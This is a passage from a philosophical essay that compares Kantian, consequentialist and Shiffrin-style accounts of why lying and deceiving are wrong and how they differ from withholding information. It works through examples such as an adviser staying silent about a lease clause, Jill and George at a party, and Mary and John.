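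"Hijacking" describes the lie much better if it means feeding a person's reasoning false premises. Ana reasons well from "he cannot end it early" and goes wrong because the premise is false. The adviser who merely says nothing gives her no such premise, so this sense does separate deceiving from many cases of withholding. But people often give each other false premises innocently. Klass describes using his office umbrella to walk home in the rain on Monday and carrying it back on Tuesday morning. A colleague who knows that he follows the forecast sees him and concludes that it is going to rain. He has caused her false belief without wronging her. An adviser who honestly misreads the lease also gives Ana a false premise, and she would not accuse him of hijacking her reasoning.

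Unlike the honest adviser, the liar has a plan for Ana's reasoning. Such a plan subjects her reason to another's will, which is the third meaning and the closest to Korsgaard's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave intact a person's capacity to respond to reasons and exploit it for their own ends. Claudia Mills similarly says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the listener. This explains why Ana would resent the liar in a way that she would not resent the adviser who misread a clause.

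But a person can also steer someone's reasoning without telling her anything false. The adviser who keeps quiet to earn his commission expects and wants Ana to decide to sign based on what she already believes. He uses her reasoning for his own end without adding anything to it.

A deceiver gives the listener a false premise and plans to steer her by it. Someone who makes an honest mistake has no such plan, while someone who stays silent out of self-interest plans to steer her without telling her anything false. If a lie wrongs Ana more than a self-interested silence does, the reason must be that the liar also corrupts her evidence. This is plausible, because the silent adviser takes advantage of a gap in her knowledge that he did not create, and she may still notice the clause if she rereads the lease. The liar has given her a reason not to reread it. This supports a difference of degree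 between lying and self-interested silence, but it does not show that a deceiver takes over her reasoning while someone who stays silent never does.

There are also cases where steering someone by a false belief seems innocent. Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, imagines a woman fleeing from a murderer who lays a false trail of footprints to the left before taking the road to the right. He thinks Kantians must condemn this as firmly as a lie, since it manipulates the murderer's reason in the same way. In his view, they have overlooked what is distinctive about lying, which is that the liar invites the listener's trust and betrays it. The murderer who follows the footprints trusts only the general rule that where there are footprints, somebody has probably walked.

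Korsgaard's account permits more deception than Pruss recognises. He discusses only her defence of lying to murderers who conceal their purpose, but she also says in a note that one may resist force with lies when force is not an option, and the same reasoning would permit leaving a false trail. Still, he is right that an argument from the misuse of reason does not distinguish a lie from other deceptions, such as removing the page on termination from Ana's copy of the lease.

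### Buss's objection that deceived people still govern themselves

The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that deception is wrong because it undermines autonomy. In "Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons" (2005), she discusses Søren Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, in which Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his love and his intentions, and then abandons her. As Martin and Strudler set out Buss's argument, a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in her circumstances, and deception does not prevent anyone from doing this. Cordelia made up her own mind about Johannes based on what she believed, so whatever he did wrong, he did not stop her from governing herself.

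Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all such influence. She calls manipulation and deception "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship, which may require them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her conclusion that the duty not to deceive "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

This second point is easier to answer. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of autonomy can deny that manipulation is wrongful when an autonomous person would welcome it. Martin and Strudler take a similar view of Beatrice and Benedick in *Much Ado About Nothing*, whose friends convince each that the other is desperately in love by staging conversations for them to overhear. Both lovers are already playing such games with each other, and neither ends up with a complaint. Cordelia never joined in such a game. She was looking for love,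 which Johannes only pretended to want.

Buss's main argument is harder to answer: Ana, too, considers the lease and makes the choice that seems justified to her. Martin and Strudler reply that the more deeply a person is mistaken about the facts, the less her choice expresses her autonomy, unless the mistake is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus knew he was gambling when he sailed west for India on the best science available to him. If he had ignored that science and relied on an astrologer, his mistake would have been his own fault. Cordelia's mistake is neither her own fault nor part of a reasonable gamble.

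This may be a good reply to Buss, but it does little to show how deceiving differs from withholding. Martin and Strudler describe someone who accidentally falls into a vat, where machines keep her brain alive and make her think she is choosing pancakes for breakfast. They find her choice less autonomous than one would like, though nobody has deceived her. By the same standard, Ana's choice is about equally defective whether the adviser lied to her or said nothing, because her mistake is the same.

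The same difficulty arises for James Stacey Taylor's *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance*, which agrees with Buss about autonomy. Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a patient's autonomy, but that either can undermine her consent to treatment. That would give doctors a reason to inform their patients as well as not to lie to them. Any account based only on how well informed the chooser is will tend to treat ignorance and false belief alike.

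Thomas Hill's *Autonomy and benevolent lies* (1984) offers another way to resist Buss. Hill considers lies that escape the usual objections because they are not malicious or self-serving, break no promise or professional obligation, and do not damage trust by being discovered. According to *A Time to Lie* (2011), he argues that respect for autonomy rules out even benevolent lies, because it involves giving people a realistic picture of their situation. He also argues that the duty to tell the truth is especially strong when someone asks directly. If autonomy requires a realistic picture, Cordelia's choice can be less than fully autonomous even though it seemed justified to her. But an adviser who says nothing about the clause also leaves Ana without a realistic picture, so this response to Buss favours disclosure, much as Korsgaard's remark about sharing knowledge does.

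The best reply for Korsgaard is to distinguish the capacity to govern oneself from the right to make a particular decision. Buss's argument concerns the capacity. But the thief who steals a voter's card doesn't impair her capacity to choose between candidates, and she still has a complaint against him. Similarly, the adviser's lie leaves Ana able to weigh one lease against another. She decides to take a flat for two secure years, but the lease she signs lets the landlord remove her at a month's notice, which she never decided to accept.

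Buss could respond that this is true of anyone who signs without noticing a clause. That is right, so the reply again depends on what the adviser did. Martin and Strudler argue that when Cordelia comes to trust Johannes, she lets him decide for her whether certain things are true, and he uses that power against her. Ana gives her adviser the same power on a smaller scale when she takes his word about early termination. If he lies, he misuses the authority she gave him over that question. If she never raised the question, she may not have given him any authority over it, although someone who trusts an adviser to warn her of dangers has arguably given him some.

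Korsgaard's argument depends on the claim that some decisions belong to the listener and that a deceiver makes them for her. Buss's premises do not contradict this claim. Buss shows that it is misleading to say that deception destroys autonomy, but Korsgaard's argument does not require that deception do so.

### The ban on lying as a rule of thumb

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may accept nearly all of Korsgaard's practical conclusions but reject her explanation of them. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, writes that utilitarians can object to paternalistic lies because the liar substitutes his own will for that of someone who has much better information about her own welfare. On this view, the Kantian ban on lying can serve as a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that utilitarians can welcome because following it tends to produce good results. Ana's right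 to decide would then be a useful fiction, or at least a right that exists because people usually do better when others respect it.

Korsgaard doubts that consequentialists are entitled to this explanation. They have to suppose that there are objective facts about what is good for people. If so, we would expect some people to become experts on those facts, and there is no reason to think each person would be the expert on her own case. Utilitarians may answer that each person knows her own pleasures. Korsgaard replies that someone may know what pleases her now without knowing what will please her later or how to bring it about. Consequentialists also can't say it is better for people to make their own mistakes, because their theory counts only how bad the mistakes are.

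She also asks readers to imagine that a political scientist has proved a panel of experts would choose better rulers than the voters do. Most people would be dismayed and would hope that somebody could refute him. If they valued the vote only for its results, they should give it up without regret. Similarly, she thinks, people who say that everyone is the best judge of her own good usually also believe that everyone has the right to judge it.

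These arguments do less damage to the rule of thumb than to the simpler claim that everybody is an expert on her own life. A utilitarian can defend the rule without thinking that Ana knows her own good particularly well. He need only think that well-meaning liars misjudge other people's good so often that a firm rule against such lies works better than deciding case by case. He can also explain why people feel guilty about a justified lie, a feeling Korsgaard thinks consequentialists must dismiss as irrational. A rule will hardly restrain anyone who breaks it without discomfort. The story about the political scientist, as Korsgaard presents it, is evidence of what most people believe, but it doesn't show that they are right.

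The two views still disagree about an adviser who lies to Ana, correctly judging that the lie will do her good and that she will never discover it. The utilitarian thinks he has broken a sensible rule and happened to do no damage, while Korsgaard thinks he has wronged her as surely as if the lie had gone badly. A utilitarian can also have a stricter rule against lying than against staying silent, perhaps because a duty to volunteer everything useful would be exhausting. But that distinction would rest on the effects of having such rules, not on anything the liar does to Ana that the silent adviser doesn't.

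## Shiffrin: lies make sincere speech unreliable

Shiffrin objects to what a liar does to speech, which people need in order to learn what others think, whereas Korsgaard objects that the liar makes a decision that belongs to the listener. Shiffrin set out her theory in *Speech Matters* (2014) and defended it in a 2019 reply to eight critics. On her view, a lie is wrong even if it leaves the listener's beliefs and decisions unchanged. She can therefore draw a sharp line between lying and staying silent, but not between deceiving and staying silent.

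### Why people need to know one another's thoughts

Ana can check what her adviser says about the lease by reading the lease. If he tells her that he thinks the flat is a bargain, she has no similar way to check that he really thinks so. She may guess his opinion from his manner, but normally she has to take his word for it. Hatzis (2019), in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, quotes Shiffrin's remark that to lie is to sully "the one road of authoritative access to oneself".

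A person's own account of her thoughts has an authority that other people's guesses lack. Barber illustrates this with someone in a subordinate social position. If others don't treat what she says about her preferences or experiences as authoritative, they can impose an interpretation that misses what she really thinks.

Shiffrin gives several reasons why moral agents need this access. Each person knows only a little about a complicated world, and learning what others think helps people understand themselves, their political community and what morality requires. Moral agents also need this access to settle conflicts. Shiffrin stresses that unless people have rational grounds to trust that their adversaries say what they think, they may have no way to end a dispute except by force. She also considers knowing the truth about other people part of responding to them as the individuals they are,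 and not merely a tool for these purposes.

She therefore counts reliable communication among the conditions of moral agency, and she calls preserving those conditions a "mandatory end", an aim every moral agent must have. This end supports a general presumption of truthfulness. A speaker should believe what she seriously asserts and make some effort to make sure it is true.

### If everyone knew that advisers might lie

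Shiffrin tests a speaker's motive by asking whether people could publicly know about it and act on it without defeating its purpose. The test resembles Kant's argument that nobody would believe promises if anyone in need could make false ones, but she applies her test to assertions in general.

Suppose it were common knowledge that advisers may lie to clients they think worry too much. Ana's adviser tells her that the landlord cannot end her lease early. He would say this if the lease had no early termination clause, but also if it had one and he thought her fears excessive. So his statement would not help her tell whether the lease had such a clause, or what he believed about it. She might still feel reassured, but she would have no *testimonial warrant*, the reason a sincere assertion gives a listener to take it as what the speaker believes.

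A public permission to stay silent would do much less damage. If everyone knew that advisers may keep quiet about whatever they would rather not discuss, Ana could infer nothing from her adviser's silence about early termination. But she could still ask him and rely on any answer he gave.

In her reply to critics, Shiffrin distinguishes three respects in which a lie is irrational or wrongful:

1. The liar's principle conflicts with ends that she herself must have as a rational and moral agent.
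2. The lie undermines the rational basis for trusting her, and so contaminates her relationship with the listener.
3. The existence and circulation of lies make it harder for people in general to trust one another's word both rationally and wholeheartedly.

The damage to the relationship gives Ana a complaint of her own. The liar's conflict with her own ends, which recalls Kant's duty to oneself, and the damage to trust in general, which recalls his wrong to humanity, would be the same whoever was listening. But Shiffrin also holds that a liar misrepresents herself to a particular person and obstructs that person's ability to have an authentic moral relationship with her. Ana takes her adviser to be telling her what he thinks, and he isn't. She could object even if she had already decided against the flat and the lie could no longer affect any decision of hers. The complaint doesn't require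 a close relationship, since Shiffrin thinks that people owe sincerity even to those with whom they have no rich reciprocal ties. The stranger on the train therefore has a clearer complaint on Shiffrin's account than on Korsgaard's.

### Lies that deceive nobody

Shiffrin calls a lie without any deceptive intent or effect a *pure lie*. In Barber's example, a speaker is talking to someone who doubts everything he hears. For amusement, the speaker says he is a lighthouse keeper, knowing that the sceptic won't believe him. Ibbieta's lie about the cemetery is not pure, because he meant his interrogators to believe something false.

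Shiffrin thinks pure lies are wrong for the same main reasons as lies that deceive. The man who claims to be a lighthouse keeper is insincere because he presents as his belief something he does not believe. This is so even though the sceptic doesn't believe him and so avoids a false belief about lighthouses. If everyone accepted that speakers may do this for amusement, serious assertions would no longer show what people think.

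Shiffrin's view of harmless remarks is less severe than it may seem, because she distinguishes what is wrong from what the law should punish. She discusses *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which a local politician had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. She argues that the state should usually tolerate people's pure lies about themselves, in recognition that citizens are equals who are all morally imperfect. She makes exceptions for settings such as testimony under oath.

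She also denies that every insincere statement is a lie. On her definition, such a statement is a lie only if the context presents it, objectively interpreted, as true and as what the speaker believes. An actor's lines do not meet this condition. More generally, a good and publicly available reason can suspend the presumption of truthfulness, creating what she calls a *justified suspended context*. A guest who praises a dull dinner speaks in such a context, because guest and host both understand that the remark is meant to convey goodwill. The murderer at the door creates another. Shiffrin allows the householder to speak falsely about where his friend is because telling the truth would make him complicit in the crime. But she doesn't think the murderer has forfeited all claim to sincerity. Simpson explains in his review of *Speech Matters* that she would not allow the householder to volunteer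 an elaborate fiction or pose as an accomplice.

An important purpose does not by itself suspend the presumption. An adviser may have a decent reason to calm his client, but she cannot tell when he is acting on it. So Ana's adviser cannot excuse his reassurance by classing it with the guest's compliments.

### Whose responsibility a false belief is

We can tell whether the adviser lied by comparing what he said with what he believed, but whether he deceived Ana depends on what she came to believe and whether he caused it. For Shiffrin, accordingly, a lie is wrong because the liar misrepresents her own mind, while deception is wrong when the speaker misrepresents the world, or lets the listener misunderstand it, and the listener was entitled to something better.

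When a speaker deceives someone by accident, the listener may be partly or wholly to blame. She may have misheard, reasoned badly, or jumped to a conclusion she wanted to reach. So to judge a deception, Shiffrin starts from the value of having accurate beliefs and then asks whether the speaker or the listener was responsible for making the listener's beliefs accurate.

She thinks silencing, the wrong of preventing others from getting a fair hearing, works in a similar way, and she uses it to illustrate how responsibility can shift. Brian has a relevant reason to mention Alice's race in a speech, and a bigoted audience then takes Alice's remarks less seriously. The fault may be entirely the audience's. But if Brian knew or should have known how they would react, he may share it, depending in part on whether he could have made his point another way. Likewise, an adviser who says something true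 may be responsible for a false conclusion the client draws from it, if he could foresee and easily prevent it.

Silence raises the same question about responsibility. Someone who says nothing has not lied, but she may have left a listener with a false belief that it was her job to prevent. For Shiffrin, then, lying differs from silence in kind, but deceiving differs from it only in degree. The adviser who stages evidence to mislead Ana is at one end of the scale, and a passer-by who knows about the clause but has never spoken to her is at the other. Careless half-truths and the silences of people she relies on fall in between.

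### The thinker's privacy

Shiffrin argues that reticence is often entirely permissible, even when it leads an audience to misunderstand, because free thinkers need privacy. Elsewhere in her reply to critics, she lists privacy among the preconditions for a thinker's full development.

Allowing reticence is compatible with Shiffrin's emphasis on sharing thoughts, because a person needs some control over her thoughts in order to have any worth sharing. If she had to report each one on request, she could hardly try out an idea before deciding whether she believed it. Kant excused reticence because people fear that others would despise them. Shiffrin's reason also applies to a person who has nothing to be ashamed of but has not made up her mind.

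The same reason does not justify lying. Control over what to reveal includes the choice to say nothing, but a liar chooses to speak and presents as her own thought something she does not believe. Shiffrin allows false statements to protect privacy only within a justified suspended context. Hatzis treats some requests that demand a yes or no and leave no room for clarification as such contexts.

Privacy is a better reason for keeping quiet about some things than about others. The adviser may think that Ana is moving too soon after a divorce, and he is entitled to keep that opinion to himself. But the clause is printed in Ana's own lease, and mentioning it would reveal nothing about him except that he had read it. Privacy therefore explains why he has no general duty to tell her everything he knows, but it doesn't excuse his silence about the clause. Shiffrin does not claim otherwise, and she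 thinks that context matters even more to how much a person must reveal than to whether she may lie.

### The four responses to Ana

The adviser lies when he says "he cannot end it early", and on Shiffrin's account he would wrong Ana even if she didn't believe him. If she does believe him, he is plainly responsible for her false belief, because he planned it.

When the adviser says "it runs for two years", he does not misrepresent what he thinks, unlike a liar. But he foresees that Ana will draw the false conclusion and wants her to, so he can hardly put the responsibility for it on her.

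Barber objects that this treats half-truths too gently, since insinuating a falsehood abuses speech just as lying does. He finds a possible reply in Shiffrin's claim that speech needs precision as well as authority, and that both depend on explicit words. For instance, people can easily evade a vaguely worded promise. Barber accepts this but denies that it sets lies apart, because liars rely on the precise meanings of words, and evasive talk threatens those meanings more than a blatant lie does.

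Barber also considers whether lies are worse because they are harder to disown. A professor who wants to keep a brilliant student out of academia may write only that her English is excellent and her attendance regular. If challenged, he can insist that he meant it as praise. Barber compares two shoplifters, one who disables a security tag and one who drops things carelessly into his bag so that he can plead absent-mindedness. The second has a better excuse if a guard stops him, but he has stolen just as much.

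Barber is right that deniability does not make a half-truth better, but explicit speech does give a listener something to rely on. If everyone knew that advisers may mislead with truths but never lie, Ana could reply, "Yes, but can he end it before then?", and trust a yes or no. If advisers might lie as well, further questions would not help her. This supports some difference between a lie and a half-truth, but not a large one, because few people want to cross-examine their advisers, and those who are misled usually don't know there is another question to ask. The boundaries of lying remain unsettled even for Shiffrin. When Langton and the philosopher David Owens raised further problems about them, Shiffrin (2020), in *Back-door Lies and Promising under Coercion*, described some of her answers as "tentative and roughly hewn".

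If the adviser confirms the rent and says nothing more, he tells no lie. Whether he wrongs Ana depends on whether it was his job to correct her belief that she can stay for two years. Shiffrin can more easily defend the answer "I would rather not go into that," because the adviser withholds information without pretending he has nothing to reveal. Korsgaard's rule condemns this refusal, but on Shiffrin's account it would be wrong only if the adviser's relationship with Ana obliged him to answer.

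### Relationships that create responsibility

Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on deception as manipulation. She thinks they should also recognise negligent deception, as lawyers often do. To distinguish it from a mere misunderstanding, she says, they would need to consider how people in a relationship depend on one another for knowledge, and when that dependence makes one person responsible for what another believes.

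Suppose Ana asks when she would have to renew, and her adviser, thinking only about dates, replies that the lease runs for two years. He has forgotten the clause and doesn't realize that she will take his answer as a promise of two secure years. He has not lied, and he isn't trying to steer her reasoning. But she came to him because she doesn't trust herself to read a lease, and he should have noticed how she would take his answer. If a stranger in a queue had made the same remark about such leases, we would be more inclined to say that she had misunderstood him.

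Shiffrin adds that negligent deception can be wrong even where intentional deception about the same information would be permissible. An intentional deceiver may have a justification that a careless one lacks, even though we usually blame people more for what they do on purpose. For example, a man may deliberately mislead a friend about where they are having dinner on Saturday because he has arranged a surprise party. If there is no party and he misleads her through carelessness, she can complain that he wasted her evening.

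This example raises a problem for Korsgaard's explanation of why deception is wrong. The careless friend has not made a decision for anyone or used anyone's reason for his own ends. If he has still wronged his listener, then deception can wrong a listener without taking over her reasoning. The wrong is that he failed to take care of a belief he was partly responsible for, and a person can also fail in that way by saying too little.

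In her reply to critics, Shiffrin suggests that institutions that keep information to themselves, or have a special role in providing knowledge, may have heightened duties to be accurate and to see that others understand. She also thinks it is particularly bad when experts lie to people who cannot check what they say. The adviser is in a weaker version of this position, because Ana has her own copy of the lease but has relied on his reading of it instead of her own. How far this makes him responsible for her beliefs depends on what she could reasonably expect him to look for when she asked him to check the rent. If she could expect him to look for the clause, his silence is the same kind of failure as the careless half-truth, and may be worse, because he noticed the clause and the careless speaker had forgotten it.

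### Whether the argument is about consequences after all

Kate Greasley suspects that Shiffrin's argument depends on the effects of lying. If lies are wrong because they damage trust, a lie that nobody discovers seems to do no harm. In that case Shiffrin has shown, at best, that people should lie strategically and convincingly.

Shiffrin replies that a liar acts on a reason that is inconsistent with *rational* trust in the liar, and that concealing the lie does not remove the inconsistency. She is not predicting that lies will stop people from trusting. If Ana never finds out that her adviser lied, she will go on trusting him, and may be reasonable to do so given what she knows. But his word does not in fact give her good grounds for trust. Shiffrin also says that she does not sum benefits across people or tell anyone to maximise them, as a consequentialist would.

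This answers the worry about concealment, but one could still ask why the public permission has to be so broad. A rule that allowed lies only in rare emergencies would leave nearly all speech reliable. Shiffrin replies that a listener usually can't tell when a speaker has a purpose important enough to justify a lie. The listener can recognise a play or a dinner party, but good purposes may arise anywhere. This is a strong reply to the paternalistic adviser, since he could judge a client too anxious for the truth in almost any consultation. It is weaker against a permission to lie only to save a life, because a listener who knew of that rule would seldom have reason to doubt what she heard.

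Hatzis mainly asks whether the law may punish pure lies, but his objection to Shiffrin also applies to her moral theory. He thinks that, although she argues from duty, she relies on a claim about what lying does to a culture of trust. She offers no evidence for this claim, he says, though she asks for better data from people who say that regulation makes speakers censor themselves. He considers trust much more resilient than she supposes, because people lie and encounter lies all the time without giving up on sincere conversation, and they learn to recognise signs of sincerity. If trust were so fragile, he adds, the many false statements that Shiffrin permits in suspended contexts would already have destroyed it.

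Shiffrin is less optimistic about this resilience. She cites failures to address climate change and nuclear weapons as signs that people do not trust one another enough, but she calls these passing observations and doesn't rest her argument on them. Her main reply is that she is concerned with whether people have good grounds for trust, and their continued trust doesn't show that they do. She can also explain why suspended contexts do little harm, because a listener who understands why an actor or a polite guest speaks insincerely has no reason to doubt what they say elsewhere.

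But Hatzis could recast his point as one about rational trust. Ana knows that some advisers lie and that some honest ones misread leases, yet it may still be rational for her to act on what hers tells her. An occasional lie makes statements less likely to be sincere, but it doesn't make them worthless. Shiffrin would say that moral relationships need more than favourable odds, which is why she asks for trust that is wholehearted as well as rational. Friends do seem to need such trust, and perhaps advisers and their clients do too. It is less obvious that strangers need it, and Shiffrin's argument is meant to cover them as well.

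Simpson accepts that insincerity works against community but thinks Shiffrin treats the damage as closer to irreparable than it is. She holds that people can rebuild moral relations even with those who have been violent towards them. Simpson argues that, if so, they can surely do the same with those who have tricked them. He concludes that there may be only a defeasible reason not to deceive a mugger or a murderer, one that an emergency can override. Ana's adviser faces no emergency, so even this weaker reason would count against his lie.

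### Lying to a liar

Several critics ask why a liar should be owed the truth. If truthfulness is a cooperative practice, it seems fair to withdraw it from those who don't cooperate. Kant, too, thought that lying back to a liar does not wrong the liar himself.

Shiffrin disagrees. She argues that people deserve respect because they have moral capacities, whether or not they use them well, so others still owe a liar sincerity. She also separates a duty from the remedy for breaking it. If someone fails to buy compulsory medical insurance, the state may fine him, but it shouldn't refuse to treat him. She thinks lying to a liar is a particularly poor remedy because he needs honest relationships to become trustworthy again.

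Suppose Ana has lied to her adviser about her income. He may confront her or stop advising her. He may also tell her less, since withholding information does not require him to misrepresent anything. But if he lies when she asks about early termination, Shiffrin would say that Ana still has a complaint against him, even if she deserves little sympathy.

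## Kantian accounts that put deceiving and withholding under one duty

For Shiffrin, a deceiver and a silent adviser can fail Ana in the same way, by leaving her with a false belief that they were responsible for preventing. Japa Pallikkathayil and Donald Wilson base their accounts of deception on a similar idea: people need true beliefs to run their own lives, so anyone who respects them has reason both to help them form true beliefs and to avoid tampering with the ones they have. If deceiving and withholding violate the same duty, a Kantian has to ask whether deceiving is still worse.

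### The duty of doxastic concern

In *The Truth About Deception*, Pallikkathayil bases her account on how a false belief affects the person who holds it. One effect is that the person can consider fewer ends. If Ana wrongly believes that her lease forbids pets, she will not consider getting a dog, even though nobody has stopped her from getting one.

A false belief also undermines a person's guidance of her own action, even if she ends up with what she wanted. Pallikkathayil's example is a traveller who boards the wrong plane and still reaches Pittsburgh, as she wanted. She did not get herself there in the way she supposed, and she would have sat just as contentedly on a plane to Denver. If the landlord never uses the clause, Ana may be in the same position in two years, having stayed as long as she planned only because he let her.

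The traveller example also helps answer Buss's objection that deceived people still govern themselves. The traveller made the choice that seemed justified to her, which is all Buss thinks autonomy requires, but her choice did not control where she went.

Pallikkathayil concludes that we have reasons to help other people reach true beliefs and reasons not to interfere with their beliefs. Both fall under her duty of doxastic (belief-related) concern. Other considerations can outweigh these reasons, and a person's own wishes also matter, as when Eric asks to be deceived.

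### Jill and George

Pallikkathayil compares deceiving with withholding through several versions of a case about Jill and George. Any fact George would want to know can illustrate them, such as that a late train is running tonight. Suppose also that Jill has an early meeting and wants to leave a party quickly.

In the first version, Jill says nothing. George has not thought about trains and has no opinion about when the last one leaves. Jill has passed up a chance to help him, but she has not changed his beliefs, and if he starts to wonder when it leaves, he can look it up.

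In the second case, Jill again says nothing, but George already believes, falsely, that the last train leaves at ten. This is worse than ignorance because he has no reason to look up the time, so he will go home early without considering whether to stay. Jill therefore has a stronger reason to speak, though she still hasn't done anything to his beliefs.

In the third version, George is wondering aloud about trains, and Jill plants last year's timetable where he will see it, to avoid a long conversation. He reads it and concludes that the last train leaves at ten. He now has the same false belief as in the second version and will leave the party at the same time, but this time Jill has interfered with his beliefs.

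Pallikkathayil thinks that interfering needs a stronger justification than failing to help. This makes sense because George is in charge of his own beliefs. When Jill merely fails to help, he can still look for himself, check his phone or ask anyone else at the party. When she plants the timetable, she turns his own efforts to find out against him. Everyone can also refrain from interfering with everyone else's beliefs, whereas nobody could help everyone learn every truth they might want.

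Whether an early meeting is a good enough reason for Jill's silence depends partly on a dispute about Kant's imperfect duties. On the "rigorist" interpretation, which Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend, a person may not pass up an act of kindness merely to pursue a morally unimportant interest of her own. Galvin, in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the "latitudinal" interpretation, on which she sometimes may. A rigorist would therefore want to know whether Jill's colleagues are depending on her or she would just like a good night's sleep. But even if the rigorists are right and her silence is wrong, it may not be as wrong as planting the timetable. Their dispute with Galvin is about when Jill must help George, and it leaves open whether interfering with him needs a better excuse than failing to help him does.

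### Conventions about who must speak

The line between helping and interfering is less natural than the timetable story suggests, because, Pallikkathayil says, it often rests on convention. Suppose a shopkeeper goes home and leaves the "open" sign lit. If doing something means moving or speaking, he has done nothing to the people who then walk across town to his shop. But shopkeepers conventionally switch the sign off when they close, so we would say he misled his customers, not that he failed to help them. If shops kept such signs lit all night as decoration, leaving the sign on would mislead nobody.

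Convention also settles who is responsible for correcting a mistake. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) gives an example from football. When a referee wrongly awards a penalty, a professional player who points out the error wins praise and fair-play prizes, but one who keeps quiet breaks no trust, because correcting such errors is the referee's job. When friends play in a park without a referee, the game depends on everyone being honest about fouls, so the same silence would be a kind of cheating.

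A line drawn by convention can carry moral weight. Conventions determine much of what belongs to whom, and a thief still wrongs the owner. In both cases a convention can decide where the line falls without deciding whether it is wrong to cross it. But because the line depends on convention, we cannot always tell interference from failure to help just by looking at what happens in the listener's mind. In the second and third versions George ends up with the same belief, and in other cases a speaker's expected role may be all that makes his silence misleading.

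### Sarah, and the separate duty not to lie

If interfering needs a stronger justification than failing to help, some reasons should justify withholding a truth but not deceiving. Pallikkathayil uses the case of Sarah, in which it is permissible to decline to tell but not to deceive, to show that there are such reasons.

Privacy is often a reason of this intermediate strength. Suppose a new colleague asks a woman why she left her last job, and the answer is painful. She may say that she would rather not discuss it, because his interest in knowing is slight and the matter is hers. It is much less clear that she may leave a forged letter of commendation on her desk for him to find, because the objection to deceiving him is stronger than the objection to withholding the answer, and her privacy may not outweigh it.

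On Pallikkathayil's view, lying also breaks a separate duty, which resembles the duty to keep a promise. Someone who makes a promise gives another person a new claim on her, and if she breaks the promise she wrongs him even if he loses nothing. An assertion can be understood in a similar way. The adviser who tells Ana that the landlord "cannot end it early" gives her his word on something false. The forged letter and the old timetable deceive people without anyone giving their word.

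This second duty lets Pallikkathayil agree with Shiffrin that lies are special without making that the whole explanation of why deception is wrong. It also complicates the comparison with withholding. If the adviser deceives Ana with a lie, he fails in doxastic concern and also breaks his word. If he hands her a copy of the lease with a page missing, he fails only in doxastic concern. So part of the reason a lie seems so much worse than silence may have nothing to do with interference.

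### The inner-freedom account

Wilson reaches a similar position from Kant's discussion of self-deception. Kant compares moral deliberation to a hearing in which a person tells her conscience what she proposes to do and why. The hearing is useless if her desires have distorted the evidence. On Wilson's reading, self-deception therefore threatens *inner freedom*, the capacity to govern oneself by reason despite competing desires.

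Wilson then argues that a duty not to do something to oneself and a duty not to do it to others should rest on a shared concern. Kant would not think that killing oneself and killing another person, in both cases to avoid discomfort, were wrong for unrelated reasons. So if self-deception is wrong because it corrupts deliberation, deceiving others should be wrong because it fails to respect their deliberation.

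Self-deception, as Wilson describes it, is a failure to pay proper attention to one's conduct and character, and people can fall into it without noticing. If deceiving others involves the same fault, inattention to what they need to know belongs in the same category as a deliberate lie. Wilson imagines someone asking for directions to an important job interview. A rival candidate might lie to her to get the job. Someone else might give her careless directions, or answer only half her question to save himself time. Wilson thinks the careless and partial answers are wrong on the same general grounds as the lie, though the lie is worse.

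Wilson recognises a weakness in the analogy, which is that a person controls her own deliberation in a way that she can't control anyone else's. Nobody can exercise inner freedom for another person, so people have to respect it in others indirectly, by protecting the conditions under which they can order their own lives. He thinks those conditions require a good deal of active help. People should volunteer relevant facts, take extra time over technical ones, and choose another moment or make a special effort when the listener is in pain or under stress. They should also support public sources of information, such as libraries.

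Wilson contrasts his account with what Tamar Schapiro calls the "deception-as-interference" model, which he finds in Korsgaard. On that model, deception is wrong because it subverts or controls another person's agency. Wilson finds it implausible to treat deliberate subversion as a fundamental wrong while ignoring carelessness that may have the same effects. He also objects that only the form of a deception matters on this model, so a lie told to save someone from disaster is as wrong as one told for profit.

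The complaint about carelessness is inconclusive as it stands. Klass's colleague, who saw the umbrella and expected rain, formed a false belief without being wronged, so the effects on a listener cannot by themselves show whether she was wronged. Shiffrin's careless half-truths are better evidence for Wilson, because the speaker is careless about a belief for which he is partly responsible. The model is also narrower than Korsgaard's view. Wilson supposes that its defenders would treat any duty to inform people as a matter of kindness, but Korsgaard says that people who ask for the truth about their own lives should normally get it, because the decision to know is theirs.

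### Mary and John

Wilson tests the two accounts on a case he adapts from Hill. Mary has recently escaped an abusive relationship with John and is still suffering from its effects. She is thinking of returning and asks a friend whether John would take her back. The friend knows that he would, and has every reason to expect that the abuse would continue and permanently damage Mary's capacity to direct her own life.

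Wilson thinks the friend should normally refuse to answer, but may deceive Mary as a last resort if Mary will take a refusal as a yes. He requires the friend to be confident of the facts and wary of her own motives, since deceiving someone is often easier than confronting her and may spare the friend the pain of watching. Mary's choice must threaten the capacity that makes learning from mistakes possible. A bad choice alone is not enough, because people are entitled to make serious mistakes and learn from them. The friend must also be willing to help Mary with the underlying problem, and must not keep deceiving her indefinitely.

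Korsgaard allows paternalistic lies only to people who cannot reason competently. She thinks it is hard to say exactly where competence ends, so she could perhaps count Mary as incompetent. Wilson objects that she would then be treating a capable adult as a child to justify lying to her. He prefers to say that Mary can still decide for herself and that the lie may be permissible anyway.

It isn't clear that this is more respectful. A friend who thinks Mary has temporarily lost the ability to decide at least doesn't claim the right to overrule her decisions while she has it. Wilson's argument also has a gap. He says that respect for Mary's inner freedom gives the friend no reason to protect this choice or to supply information that would help her make it. That explains why the friend may withhold the truth, but not why he may tell her something false. To justify the lie, Wilson seems to need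 to add that it protects Mary's capacity in the long run, and this comes close to treating inner freedom as a goal to promote, which he says it is not.

He also allows the friend's options in a particular order, with refusal first and deception last. Withholding is therefore still easier to justify than deceiving, even in a case chosen to show that deception can be respectful.

### A difference of strength

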